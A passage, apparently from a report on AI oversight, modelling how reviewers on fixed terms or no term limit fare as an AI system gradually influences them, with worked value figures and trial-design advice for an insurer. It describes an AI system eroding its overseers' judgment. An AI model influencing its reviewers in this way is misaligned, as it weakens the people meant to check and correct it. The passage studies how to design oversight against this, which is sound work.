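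The trial must also last long enough for the system's influence to show. In the earlier model with slow influence, a team on one-year terms is always worth 0.53. A new team with no term limit is worth 0.60 after one year, because its members have learned the job and the system hasn't yet influenced them much. The two teams are about equal after eighteen months, and the team with no limit then falls to 0.48 after two years and 0.41 after four. An organisation that stopped the trial after a year would conclude that rotation does harm, even though rotation would be the better policy after about eighteen months.

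By the end of the four years, the reviewers might be checking a system that behaves quite differently from the one they started with. The trial would still be fair as long as both groups always saw the same version. But if each major update partly resets the system's influence on reviewers, for instance because they become wary again, the team with no limit would decline more slowly than the model predicts. The insurer could check for this by testing both groups just before and after every update.
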